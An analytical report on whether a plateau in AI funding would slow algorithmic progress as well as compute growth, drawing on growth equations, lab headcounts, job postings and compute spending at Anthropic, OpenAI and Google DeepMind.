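# Would an AI funding plateau also slow algorithmic progress? Researchers and R&amp;D spending as inputs

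## What is the argument, and what ideas does it rest on?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in methods, software and data that lets a model reach a given level of performance with less computing power. Examples include better network designs and cleaner training data. Along with growth in computing power, it is one of the two broad sources of the advance in AI since the early 2010s.

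As AI companies have spent more, they have bought more computing power every year and multiplied their research staffs. Spending cannot keep multiplying indefinitely, and when it levels off, growth in computing power will slow. The effect on algorithmic progress is much less clear. Progress might continue with the people and machines already in place if better algorithms come mostly from insight, but it will slow too if they come from ever larger teams running ever more experiments.

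A funding plateau is a period in which money for AI development stops growing or grows much more slowly, as distinct from a cut, in which it falls. Neither had begun by late 2026. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *AI scaling*, a page by the research group Epoch AI.

### How to measure software progress

Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how much computing power newer networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

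Training compute is the computing power used in the runs that produce a released model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by Benjamin Todd for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours (March 2025, updated October 2026), gives an example. If a lab uses 4 times as much training compute as last year, and better algorithms make each unit go 3 times as far, effective compute rises 12-fold. With last year's algorithms, the lab would have needed 12 times last year's training compute to get the same model.

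Growth rates are easier to compare in log points (natural logarithms), because factors that multiply can then be added. In Todd's example, hardware contributes about 1.4 log points a year and software about 1.1, for a total of about 2.5. If training compute stops growing but algorithmic efficiency still triples every year, effective compute grows at a little under half its old pace. If the plateau also cuts the yearly algorithmic gain from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, effective compute grows at about a sixth of its old pace.

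The example uses 3 for convenience. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess closer to 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

Research effort (R) is the combined input to algorithmic progress from human researchers, experimental compute and AI systems that do research. Experimental compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas rather than to train a model for release. Inference compute is the computing power that runs trained models, including any that do research.

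Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link effort to progress with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Their main model counts only experimental compute as effort. With R in its place, the equation reads

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} R^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ captures duplication. When it is below 1, doubling the effort at one time less than doubles the rate of discovery, for instance because two teams chase the same idea. The exponent β captures diminishing returns, the degree to which further improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, is proportional to $R^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. That growth rate holds steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same pace, which gives

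$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_R$$

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research (r), the number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort. As long as β is above zero, steady exponential progress requires exponentially growing effort. If growth in effort halves, growth in efficiency eventually halves too, whether r is large or small.

### The argument in steps

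1. Growing research effort produced the algorithmic progress of recent years. Evidence that the gains came from somewhere else, or that they kept their pace through years when effort was flat, would break this step.
2. Each improvement takes more effort than the one before. This fails if a research staff of constant size, with constant computing power, can deliver the same percentage gain year after year, which is the case where β is zero.
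3. The same money pays for chips, experiments and researchers. This fails if labs short of money protect their research, for example by shrinking the largest training runs while hiring and experiments keep growing.
4. A funding plateau therefore slows software as well as hardware. Even if everything above is true, this fails if AI systems can do research cheaply enough for total effort to keep growing on a flat budget.

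The idea that improvements get harder to find has the longest record of evidence, though much of it comes from outside AI. Hernandez and Brown quote work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on Moore's law, the doubling of chip density roughly every two years, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as it did in the early 1970s. The idea that the same funding pays for both computing power and staff has had less scrutiny. Whitfill and colleagues think it plausible that growth in the two would slow together, since the same investment process drives both, but they assume this and do not test it.

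The sources of past algorithmic gains are uncertain. An earlier estimate found that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran ablation experiments, which remove an innovation from a model and measure how much worse it performs. At small scale, the innovations they tested explained less than a 10-fold gain, and others from the literature explained less than another 10-fold. Much of the remainder seems to come from a few changes whose benefit grows with training compute, mainly the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to the transformer behind today's language models. Epoch AI reports that the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold in training runs of $10^{15}$ operations and 26-fold at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Some of the apparent yearly progress may therefore come from using an old idea in bigger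 models rather than from new ideas. However, the experiments were tiny by industry standards, and the larger figures extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also credits better training data with a large share of the gains.

A funding plateau would still slow software progress under either finding, because bigger training runs and better data also cost money. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a plateau would slow measured efficiency gains directly by limiting training compute, and the number of researchers would matter less than it does in the argument. The argument's conclusion could still be true even though its first step is partly wrong.

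### Slower growth, flat inputs and cuts

People often conflate three situations when they talk about a plateau: inputs growing more slowly, staying flat, or falling. The equation above gives very different results for each. The table uses the simplest case, where λ and β both equal 1 and each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the one before. It assumes that effort and efficiency both triple every year until input growth changes. The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast.

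| Research effort after the change | Efficiency gain, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling each year | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.0× | 27× |
| Grows 1.7× a year (half the old rate in log points) | 2.5× | 2.0× | 1.9× | 9.4× |
| Stays flat | 2.1× | 1.5× | 1.3× | 4.3× |
| Halves at once, then stays flat | 1.5× | 1.4× | 1.3× | 2.6× |

Efficiency rises in every row because researchers keep the methods they have already found, so even a cut in effort only slows the arrival of new ones. With slower growth in effort, the yearly gain settles at a lower rate, here 1.7-fold, but with flat effort it keeps shrinking towards nothing. In this example, ending the growth in effort reduces progress far more than halving effort does. Going from tripling to flat effort lowers the three-year total from 27-fold to 4.3-fold, while halving the effort as well lowers it only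 to 2.6-fold.

Research inputs can also keep growing when funding is flat. 80,000 Hours estimates that chip efficiency improves by about 30% a year, so a constant hardware budget still buys more computing power each year. A constant salary budget pays for no more researchers each year, and for fewer if pay rises. Under a flat budget, research effort would therefore probably keep growing for some time, but more slowly, and people would make up a shrinking part of it.

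The slowdown in hardware may be gradual. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) describes investors who scale up in stages and wait for returns before committing more. It estimates that every tenfold increase in a lab's computing power adds roughly a year between planning a project and deploying the result, because the lab must build data centres, then power plants, and eventually wait for new chip factories. This would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. In the meantime, labs would run fewer or smaller experiments, and new algorithmic ideas would be harder to find.

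### Where the argument comes from

An early version of the argument appears as an aside in Hernandez and Brown's paper. They noted that private investment in AI startups had risen from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and wrote that "it seems likely this was important to maintaining algorithmic progress". They did not test the idea and declined to forecast whether the efficiency trend would continue. Investment and algorithmic efficiency both rose over those six years, but that is weak evidence that one caused the other.

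Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the forecast in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He describes the 2020s as a one-time scale-up, because a lab can go from million-dollar models to clusters costing $100 billion or $1 trillion only once, and after that spending can grow little faster than the economy. He expects algorithmic gains to slow for a similar reason, as growth in money and people "necessarily slows down", with most of the strongest technical talent already working on AI. He calls this the hardest part of his forecast to predict. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* considers only money and reaches a similar date, arguing that funding cannot sustain the current pace of scaling beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

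Todd's article gives the fullest account of the workforce. He argues that each discovery makes the next one harder, so a constant rate of progress ultimately requires an exponentially growing number of researchers. The workforce has been growing this way. OpenAI alone went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, though Todd admits it is hard to say which of them are advancing capabilities rather than selling the product or doing other research. If the relevant workforce must double every one to three years, the supply of suitable people eventually runs out. Over ten years, doubling every three years means about 10 times as many researchers, and doubling every year means about 1,000 times as many. Todd thinks growth can easily continue to the end of the decade and will probably start to slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can substitute for researchers by then.

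Todd's argument differs from one about funding because the limits he describes are mostly physical and human. He thinks money may well be available, because AI revenue is growing so fast, and that chip production is the tighter constraint on hardware. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced manufacturing capacity, and from 2029 the supply of lithography machines might let world chip output grow only 20% a year. Combined with the 30% annual improvement in the chips, that would make computing power for AI grow about 50% a year, compared with 3- to 5-fold recently. Less computing power also means fewer experiments, so algorithmic progress would slow along with hardware. Todd estimates that if growth in computing power and in the workforce both slow dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

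Todd's case therefore supports the claim that progress needs ever more effort, but it does little to show that a shortage of money would be what limits that effort. A funding plateau in 2028 would take effect before the talent pool he describes ran out, and generous funding in 2033 would not replenish it.

Whitfill and colleagues turned the reasoning into a forecasting model. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability. In their model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon, because both training compute and algorithmic progress slow. The result depends on their stated assumption that experimental compute is the bottleneck and research labour, whether from people or AI systems, is not. That assumption rules out the most important way the argument could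 fail. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) leaves that possibility open. Limits on chips, investment and recruiting bend its projected trend downwards, and the automation of AI research bends it upwards.

Some researchers expect the upward force to be stronger. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, AI systems that did the research themselves could sustain or even speed up progress without additional hardware. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes the milder view that better algorithms and more efficient chips can advance AI but are unlikely to make up fully for slower growth in computing power.

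## How fast has the AI research workforce grown?

Since 2023, OpenAI has roughly doubled its staff each year and Anthropic has roughly tripled its own. Their research staffs have probably grown more slowly, because much of their recent hiring is for sales and customer support. If research staff grow half as fast as total staff, an analyst who measures human effort by total staff will estimate the returns to research at half their true size.

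### Headcounts at three labs

The main public record is a database of AI companies that Epoch AI compiles from company statements and press reports. Epoch AI tries to count only full-time permanent staff, leaving out groups such as part-time data contractors. The record was thin when *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) described it, with seven companies and 40 staff counts, 16 of which were for a particular division. The count of 52 people at OpenAI in 2016 comes from a tax form that lists everyone the organisation employed during the year, so the year-end number may have been lower.

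Growth sped up in 2023. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI went from 375 employees in February to 770 by the end of the year, while Anthropic went from 85 to 300. Smaller developers also grew quickly. Cohere, which makes language models, went from 150 to 275, and the video company Synthesia went from 139 to 300.

Anthropic's headcount is the best documented, because the company reported it in the registration filing for its stock-market listing. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, up from some 940 when 2024 ended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI's latest count has weaker support. Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026) relays a March Financial Times story that put the staff at 4,500, citing two people with knowledge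 of the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

The evidence on Google DeepMind is the weakest of the three. Estimates that mix press reports with market-research counts suggest that it had about 6,700 people in 2025 and was growing about 1.4-fold a year.

| Lab | Date | Staff | Growth per year since previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2016 | 52 | n/a | You and colleagues |
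| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | 1.4× | The Information |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | 2.4× | The Information |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | about 3,000 | 2.9× | 80,000 Hours |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | 1.5× | Republic World |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | n/a | The Information |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | at least 3.5× | The Information |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | about 940 | 3× | EconoTimes |
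| Anthropic | September 2026 | about 5,300 | 2.7× | EconoTimes |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | about 6,700 | 1.4× (long-run trend) | Press and market-research estimates |

Anthropic's staff tripled every year over the whole period, and the growth rate has fallen only a little as the company has become larger. OpenAI's growth has been more uneven. It appears to have slowed to 1.5-fold in the year to March 2026, although that estimate compares two round numbers from different sources.

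The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. That would mean adding 3,500 people in about nine months, a pace of roughly 2.1-fold a year. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a job-alert service, shows 749 open roles on 21 August 2026. The number in early March was probably around 700, since *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) counted 21 openings for chip work and put them at 3% of OpenAI's listings. So five months after the plan became public, OpenAI was advertising about as many jobs as it had in early March. But one listing can lead to ten hires or to none, so it is unclear from these counts whether OpenAI will meet its target or miss it by a wide margin.

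### Why published growth rates disagree

Published figures for OpenAI's workforce growth range from about 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year. Over five years, the workforce would grow about 10-fold at the lower rate and 64-fold at the higher rate.

Most of the gap comes from the choice of starting year. OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year between 2016 and March 2026, but about 2.2-fold a year when measured from 2023, which leaves out the years of slower growth before ChatGPT. Both figures are correct, but each belongs with a measure of algorithmic progress over the same years. Dividing efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 by hiring growth from 2023 to 2026 would compare the output of a small, slowly growing workforce with the growth of a much larger one.

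Growth estimates also depend on the source of the headcounts. Firms such as RocketReach, PitchBook and LeadIQ sell estimates of company headcounts, using methods they do not fully publish. Their estimates for OpenAI matched press reports until the end of 2023, then rose to about twice the reported figures. In 2025, the market-research counts implied 2-fold annual growth, while the press reports in Epoch AI's database implied 1.7-fold. The press reports look more reliable. Market-research counts put OpenAI at about 7,400 people in 2025, but the Financial Times reported only 4,500 some months later, with no sign of mass layoffs in between. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had already cautioned against the higher numbers.

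Dates are another source of error. Some estimates give only a year, and moving them to a different point within that year can change the fitted growth factor by as much as 0.4. Even when a source has a precise date, its figure may be older. A profile of Anthropic by the journalist Stephanie Palazzolo, last updated on 18 May 2026, puts the company's staff at around 3,000. If Anthropic grew at the steady pace its filing implies, it passed 3,000 in early March and had about 3,700 employees by mid-May. The profile's number was probably two or three months old.

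Epoch AI warns in its work on revenue per employee that a newly reported headcount may date from months earlier. To fill the gap, it assumes that staff have kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. That is reasonable for estimating revenue per employee, but the resulting headcounts cannot serve as evidence that hiring has kept its pace, because Epoch calculated them by assuming that it has. A slowdown in hiring would show up late in such figures, making the start of a plateau harder to detect.

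Google DeepMind's headcount raises a different difficulty because DeepMind is a division of a much larger company. OpenAI's total includes lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, but many of their counterparts at Google work outside DeepMind. For example, Google's existing sales organisation distributes its Gemini models. Some Google employees who work on AI research or products may also sit outside the division. DeepMind's headcount jumped in 2023 when Google merged it with another research group, Google Brain, so not all of its growth came from hiring. Its growth of 1.4-fold a year is therefore hard to compare with the growth in OpenAI's total, though it may be a better guide to how fast a lab's technical staff grows because it excludes many employees in other departments.

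### How many of the staff do research?

Job postings are the best public evidence on the mix of jobs at AI companies. Denain and Hutcheson categorized the open roles at leading labs in early March 2026. Sales and related work was the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Over the previous year, its share of openings rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

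Much of the growth was in technical jobs helping customers use existing AI models, with titles such as "Forward Deployed Engineer". These jobs rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. OpenAI also had 15 openings for a consumer device and seven for robotics. A lab can therefore add many technical staff without adding many people who look for better training methods.

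A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic's research staff may have grown more slowly than its total headcount. If half of its 940 employees at the end of 2024 were researchers, and researchers made up 12% of net growth after that, research staff would have grown from 470 to about 990 by September 2026. That is 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the whole company. If only a fifth of the original employees were researchers, the rate would be about 2.1-fold. Both estimates may be somewhat low, because sales made up a smaller share of openings in early 2025 and research may have made up a larger one. Applying OpenAI's 7% research share to its planned 3,500 extra jobs gives about 245 researchers.

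Job postings are a loose guide to hiring. A team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. Labs may also recruit researchers differently from salespeople, for instance by approaching well-known scientists directly, in which case listings would understate research hiring. It is also unclear which jobs count as research. Anthropic was recruiting people to build the simulated environments in which models practise new skills, and OpenAI wanted specialists in its own chips. Better environments can improve a model, as new algorithms can, so counting only people with "researcher" in their title is too narrow. Counting all staff is too broad.

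Labs also differ in what work they do in-house. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 27 openings for work on human-generated training data, which other labs tend to contract out. Two companies could therefore use the same amount of labour to develop their models but report quite different staff numbers. Tracking one company's headcount over time avoids most of this problem, provided the company does not change what it outsources.

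None of this evidence gives the number of researchers at any lab or how that number has changed over time. But the available clues all suggest that research staff at the fast-growing labs has recently grown more slowly than the 2- to 3-fold a year of their payrolls, with about 1.5- to 2-fold a year seeming more plausible.

### Growth in the wider field

Labs draw on a much larger population of researchers, and the evidence on its growth is even weaker. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors for its 2025 conference. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) studied more than 10,000 of these authors. It describes this group as elite talent, so considerably more people do some kind of AI research.

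The study tracks where researchers train and work, and provides little information on how fast their total number grows. The number of accepted authors would be an imperfect measure of that growth anyway. It depends partly on how many papers the conference accepts, and it misses researchers whose employers keep their work secret. The secrecy problem may be getting worse. Google was the top institution in the study's 2022 edition, and Peking University was the top institution in 2025. Universities have more reason to publish than companies guarding commercial secrets, so the change could reflect less open publication at Google as well as stronger research in China.

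The study's regional figures bear on how easily American labs can recruit. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of the researchers working in the United States fell from 46% to 34%, while the share in China rose from 27% to 41%. If these figures are accurate, the number of top researchers in the United States grew about 10% a year more slowly than the number worldwide. The 2022 edition used a much smaller sample, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

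Immigration still helps American employers. The study finds that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025, while China had a net loss of 1,729. But the share of Chinese-trained researchers who work in China rose from 57% to 69% in three years, which the study attributes to better jobs at home and tighter American visa rules. Growth in the world's supply of researchers therefore doesn't guarantee growth in the supply available to labs in San Francisco.

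About 2.5% of American job postings now mention AI skills, according to Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026). That share rose 55% in the latest year and nearly 300% over a decade, or about 15% a year on average. It has risen only 72% since 2022, so most of the recent increase came in a single year. Even that year's growth was slower than Anthropic's, and many of the postings are for people who will use AI tools rather than build them. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* uses a machine-learning classifier to pick out jobs that directly contribute to building AI systems from American postings between January 2010 and February 2026. This group is closer to the research workforce, but it still includes people who deploy systems as well as those who improve the underlying methods.

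Doctoral training responds slowly to demand. A doctorate often takes about five years, so a student who entered the field because of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, would typically finish around 2028. Labs also hire people without doctorates, and a good software engineer or physicist can retrain much faster. But Anthropic has repeatedly tripled its staff in a year, and universities cannot increase their output of experienced researchers that quickly. The delay also means the supply of new graduates could keep rising for several years after funding levels off, as students who enrolled during the boom finish their degrees.

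The field as a whole has therefore probably grown more slowly than the leading labs, although no single data series shows this. The labs could grow faster because they started small. A company with 85 employees can triple by adding 170 people, which barely affects other employers, but a company with 5,300 would need 10,600 more and would have to draw heavily on other employers or on people new to the field. At its recent rate of growth, Anthropic's total staff would equal the number of NeurIPS 2025 authors by about spring 2028.

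### How much of the growth is people changing jobs?

When a researcher moves from one leading lab to another, the new lab's headcount rises but total research effort stays about the same, unless the researcher is more productive in the new job. The headcount growth rate of a lab that is gaining staff from its competitors would therefore overstate growth in the industry's research effort.

Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists only 41 publicly reported moves between leading labs from January 2025 to late August 2026, while Anthropic alone added more than 4,000 employees over roughly the same period. Of the 41 moves, 24 were to Meta, including 13 in June 2025. The total is a minimum because the list covers only moves that became public. These usually involve prominent people, so the list provides little information about ordinary engineers.

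*#2 AI Labs*, a broader analysis of staff retention, finds that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1. These ratios don't measure how many people moved. The analysis also reports that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. OpenAI's figure implies that it loses about 18% of new recruits a year, so it must hire many people just to keep its headcount level.

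Adding the labs' headcounts together cancels out staff moves between them. In autumn 2025 DeepMind had perhaps 6,700 people, OpenAI 3,700 and Anthropic 1,900, if the last two grew smoothly between their known counts. If DeepMind and OpenAI then kept growing 1.4-fold and 1.5-fold a year, and Anthropic grew as its filing shows, the three together would have grown about 1.6-fold by autumn 2026. If OpenAI was instead on course for 8,000 people, they would have grown about 1.7-fold. These counts still include all employees, and the totals depend heavily on the uncertain estimate for DeepMind. Even so, they suggest that the largest labs together have grown far more slowly than Anthropic alone, which tripled.

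People who arrive from universities or other technology companies are harder to classify. When an academic AI researcher joins a lab, the field's workforce doesn't grow, but the move may still speed up progress if the lab provides far more computing power for experiments. A physicist or database engineer who switches to AI adds to the workforce. No public dataset separates these groups well enough to determine each group's share of lab growth.

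The right growth rate to use in the equation also depends on how freely methods spread. If labs quickly learn of each other's discoveries, each lab draws on the work of the whole field, so the field's slower growth rate is the relevant one. If labs keep their best methods secret, each one depends more on its own researchers, and a lab that hires from its rivals can speed up its own progress while slowing theirs.

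## How fast have research budgets grown, and what do they buy?

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. Staff numbers at both companies have grown more slowly. Much of the money pays for serving customers rather than research. A dollar of research spending also buys more computing power than it did in 2023, but probably less of a researcher's time.

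### Spending at the labs

The firmest numbers come from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. The company spent about $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure from January to June 2026, up from $2.3 billion in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This 3.8-fold rise is close to the long-run rate. Epoch AI estimates the full-year total for 2025 at $6.8 billion, based on reporting by The Information.

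OpenAI's spending is less certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) relies on media reports for 2025 and on testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about what the company would spend in 2026.

| Company | Period | Compute spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | $0.43 billion | You |
| Anthropic | 2025 | about $6.8 billion | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | EconoTimes |
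| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | You |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $16 billion | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | 2026 (planned) | $50 billion | Epoch AI |

Anthropic's total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Some of the increase did not pay for research, because the third-quarter total includes $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Anthropic also rented computing power under short-term contracts, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals.

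Losses are a poor guide to research budgets. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but most of that came from revaluing notes and other financing instruments as the company's value rose. Its operating loss in the same period was only about $1.3 billion.

Google and Meta don't publish comparable figures for their AI labs. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's AI computing power, and that the rest goes to cloud customers and products such as recommendation systems. Treating all of Google's chip spending as a research budget would therefore at least double the true figure.

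### How a research budget divides

Epoch AI has broken down the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. R&D compute here means all computing power used for research and training, but not for running models for customers.

| Share of total costs | R&D compute | Running models for customers | Staff | Other |
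|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30% (staff and other combined) | n/a |
| Minimax, first nine months of 2025 | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

Staff accounted for 25% of combined spending on staff and R&D compute at Minimax, 28% at Z.ai and at most 41% at Anthropic. These figures are in line with an older estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. The older estimate appears in a review of the evidence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether AI could speed up its own development without more outside inputs.

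Estimating a more recent staff share for Anthropic takes some guesswork. The company spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026 (Kabir 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). If research used 60% of its computing power, as in 2025, R&D compute cost about $6 billion and staff made up 22% of the combined bill. Customer demand has boomed since 2025, so research may now get a smaller part of the computing power. If it got a third, the staff share would be 34%. Both figures count everyone's pay, including that of salespeople. If half the pay went to people doing research, the staff share would be between 12% and 20%.

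Final training runs, the ones that produce released models, use a small share of R&D compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that these runs took only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and similar estimates for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models. Everything else is usually called experimental compute, which includes both large training runs for models that were never released and small tests of new ideas, though nobody outside the labs knows in what proportion.

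This split weakens one objection to the slowdown argument, which is that labs short of money could protect research by shrinking their largest training runs. If final runs take 10% of R&D compute, a lab that cancelled all of them could expand its experiments by only 11%, and only once. Labs could divert more compute from serving customers, but those customers bring in revenue.

AI systems that do research use some of the same chips. In their paper published on 15 September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported finding no data on how much. Two days later, Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development had used about 12% of its R&D compute during one week in July, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic gave the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development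 inside frontier labs*, where it proposed that labs track how they allocate compute.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it doubled about every four weeks. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and if it ended near Anthropic's 12%, it started at about 0.1%. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page gives almost the same growth rate for OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay. Those prices probably exceed what the agents cost OpenAI to run, but that affects the level of spending more than its growth.

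### Separating prices from quantities

A budget can triple without tripling the research it pays for, because prices change as well. Cunningham and colleagues split the growth of R&D spending into two parts:

$$g_{\text{spend}} = g_{\text{prices}} + g_R$$

Here g_prices is the growth in the prices of research inputs and g_R is the growth in research effort, both in log points. Each is an average over computing power, staff and AI systems, weighted by each input's share of the budget.

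The weights rest on the assumption that labs divide their budgets to get the most research for their money, so that the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of research. In that case, if staff take 25% of the budget, 1% more staff adds 0.25% to research effort. Real labs cannot adjust their spending so freely. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, so its budget shares partly reflect what it expected to need when it signed those contracts.

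Suppose a lab spends 75% of its research budget on computing power and 25% on staff, then triples both in a year. Over that year chips become 30% more cost-effective, which Epoch AI gives as the usual rate of improvement, and pay rises by an assumed 50%. The lab gets 3.9 times as much computing power (3 × 1.3) but only twice as many staff (3 ÷ 1.5). Research effort grows by

$$0.75 \times \ln 3.9 + 0.25 \times \ln 2 \approx 1.19$$

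log points, or 3.3-fold. Prices fell slightly overall, even though pay jumped, because chips have three times the weight.

In 2026, however, the hourly price of renting a graphics chip has risen by about 30%. If the lab paid that increase on all its computing power, its tripled budget would buy much less.

| | Growth in spending | Growth in quantity if chips are 30% more cost-effective | Growth in quantity if computing power costs 30% more |
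|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (75% of budget) | 3× | 3.9× | 2.3× |
| Staff (25% of budget) | 3× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| Research effort | 3× | 3.3× | 2.2× |

With a flat budget and cheaper chips, effort would still grow about 10% a year, but the lab would have to lay off a third of its staff to afford rising pay. If pay stopped rising because money had become scarce, the lab could keep everyone and effort would grow about 22%.

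OpenAI's record up to 2025 fits the case in which chips get cheaper. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, its computing power grew roughly 4-fold a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips (a common unit of measurement) to about 1.7 million. Spending grew about 3-fold a year, so the cost per unit of computing power must have fallen by around a quarter each year.

It is less clear how much computing power the spending buys in 2026. Rental prices have risen, but the increase mostly affects computing power that labs rent at short notice. Older contracts and more efficient new chips hold down the average cost. In May, Epoch AI still expected Anthropic and OpenAI to roughly quadruple their computing power during the year. Anthropic has relied heavily on expensive short-term rentals, so its third-quarter spending probably overstates how much its computing power grew.

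Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index suits AI research, because the cost of computing power falls quickly and wages do not. Measured growth in computing power also depends on what the power is used for. According to Epoch AI, the total capacity of AI chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw capacity for calculation grew 2.6-fold. Using raw capacity to measure growth in the capacity to run agents would miss more than a third of it in log points. For experiments, raw capacity could instead overstate growth. If useful experiments have to get bigger as models do, a lab with three times the computing power might run no more of them than before.

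### What a researcher costs

Kabir calculates that compensation at Anthropic averaged $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 million a year. This appears to be the quarter's total compensation divided by the 5,300 people employed at the end of the quarter. Anthropic was growing quickly, so its average headcount was lower and average pay was probably nearer $120,000 a month.

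It is unclear whether that average has been rising, because the only 2025 figure for Anthropic's staff costs includes other expenses. Average pay would also be a misleading measure of how the cost of hiring researchers has changed. Anthropic has been hiring many salespeople, who presumably earn less than its researchers, so average pay could fall even as researchers became more expensive to hire.

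Companies compete hardest for a few well-known researchers. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited heavily for its new AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs. CEO Mark Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to top researchers, offered them enormous pay packages and promised them industry-leading computing power. One researcher, whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion, left in September 2026 after about a year.

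If a company paid one recruit $1 billion evenly over four years, it would spend as much on that person each year as Anthropic spends on about 200 average employees. In spending data, that looks like a big increase in research, even if the recruit came from a rival lab and the industry gained nobody.

Such pay may still be rational. If Anthropic spends $6 billion a quarter on R&D compute, using it 1% more effectively is worth $240 million a year. So a researcher who reliably chooses better experiments is worth more to a lab with a larger computing budget, even if their skills have not changed. If so, top researchers' pay should stop rising when computing budgets stop growing.

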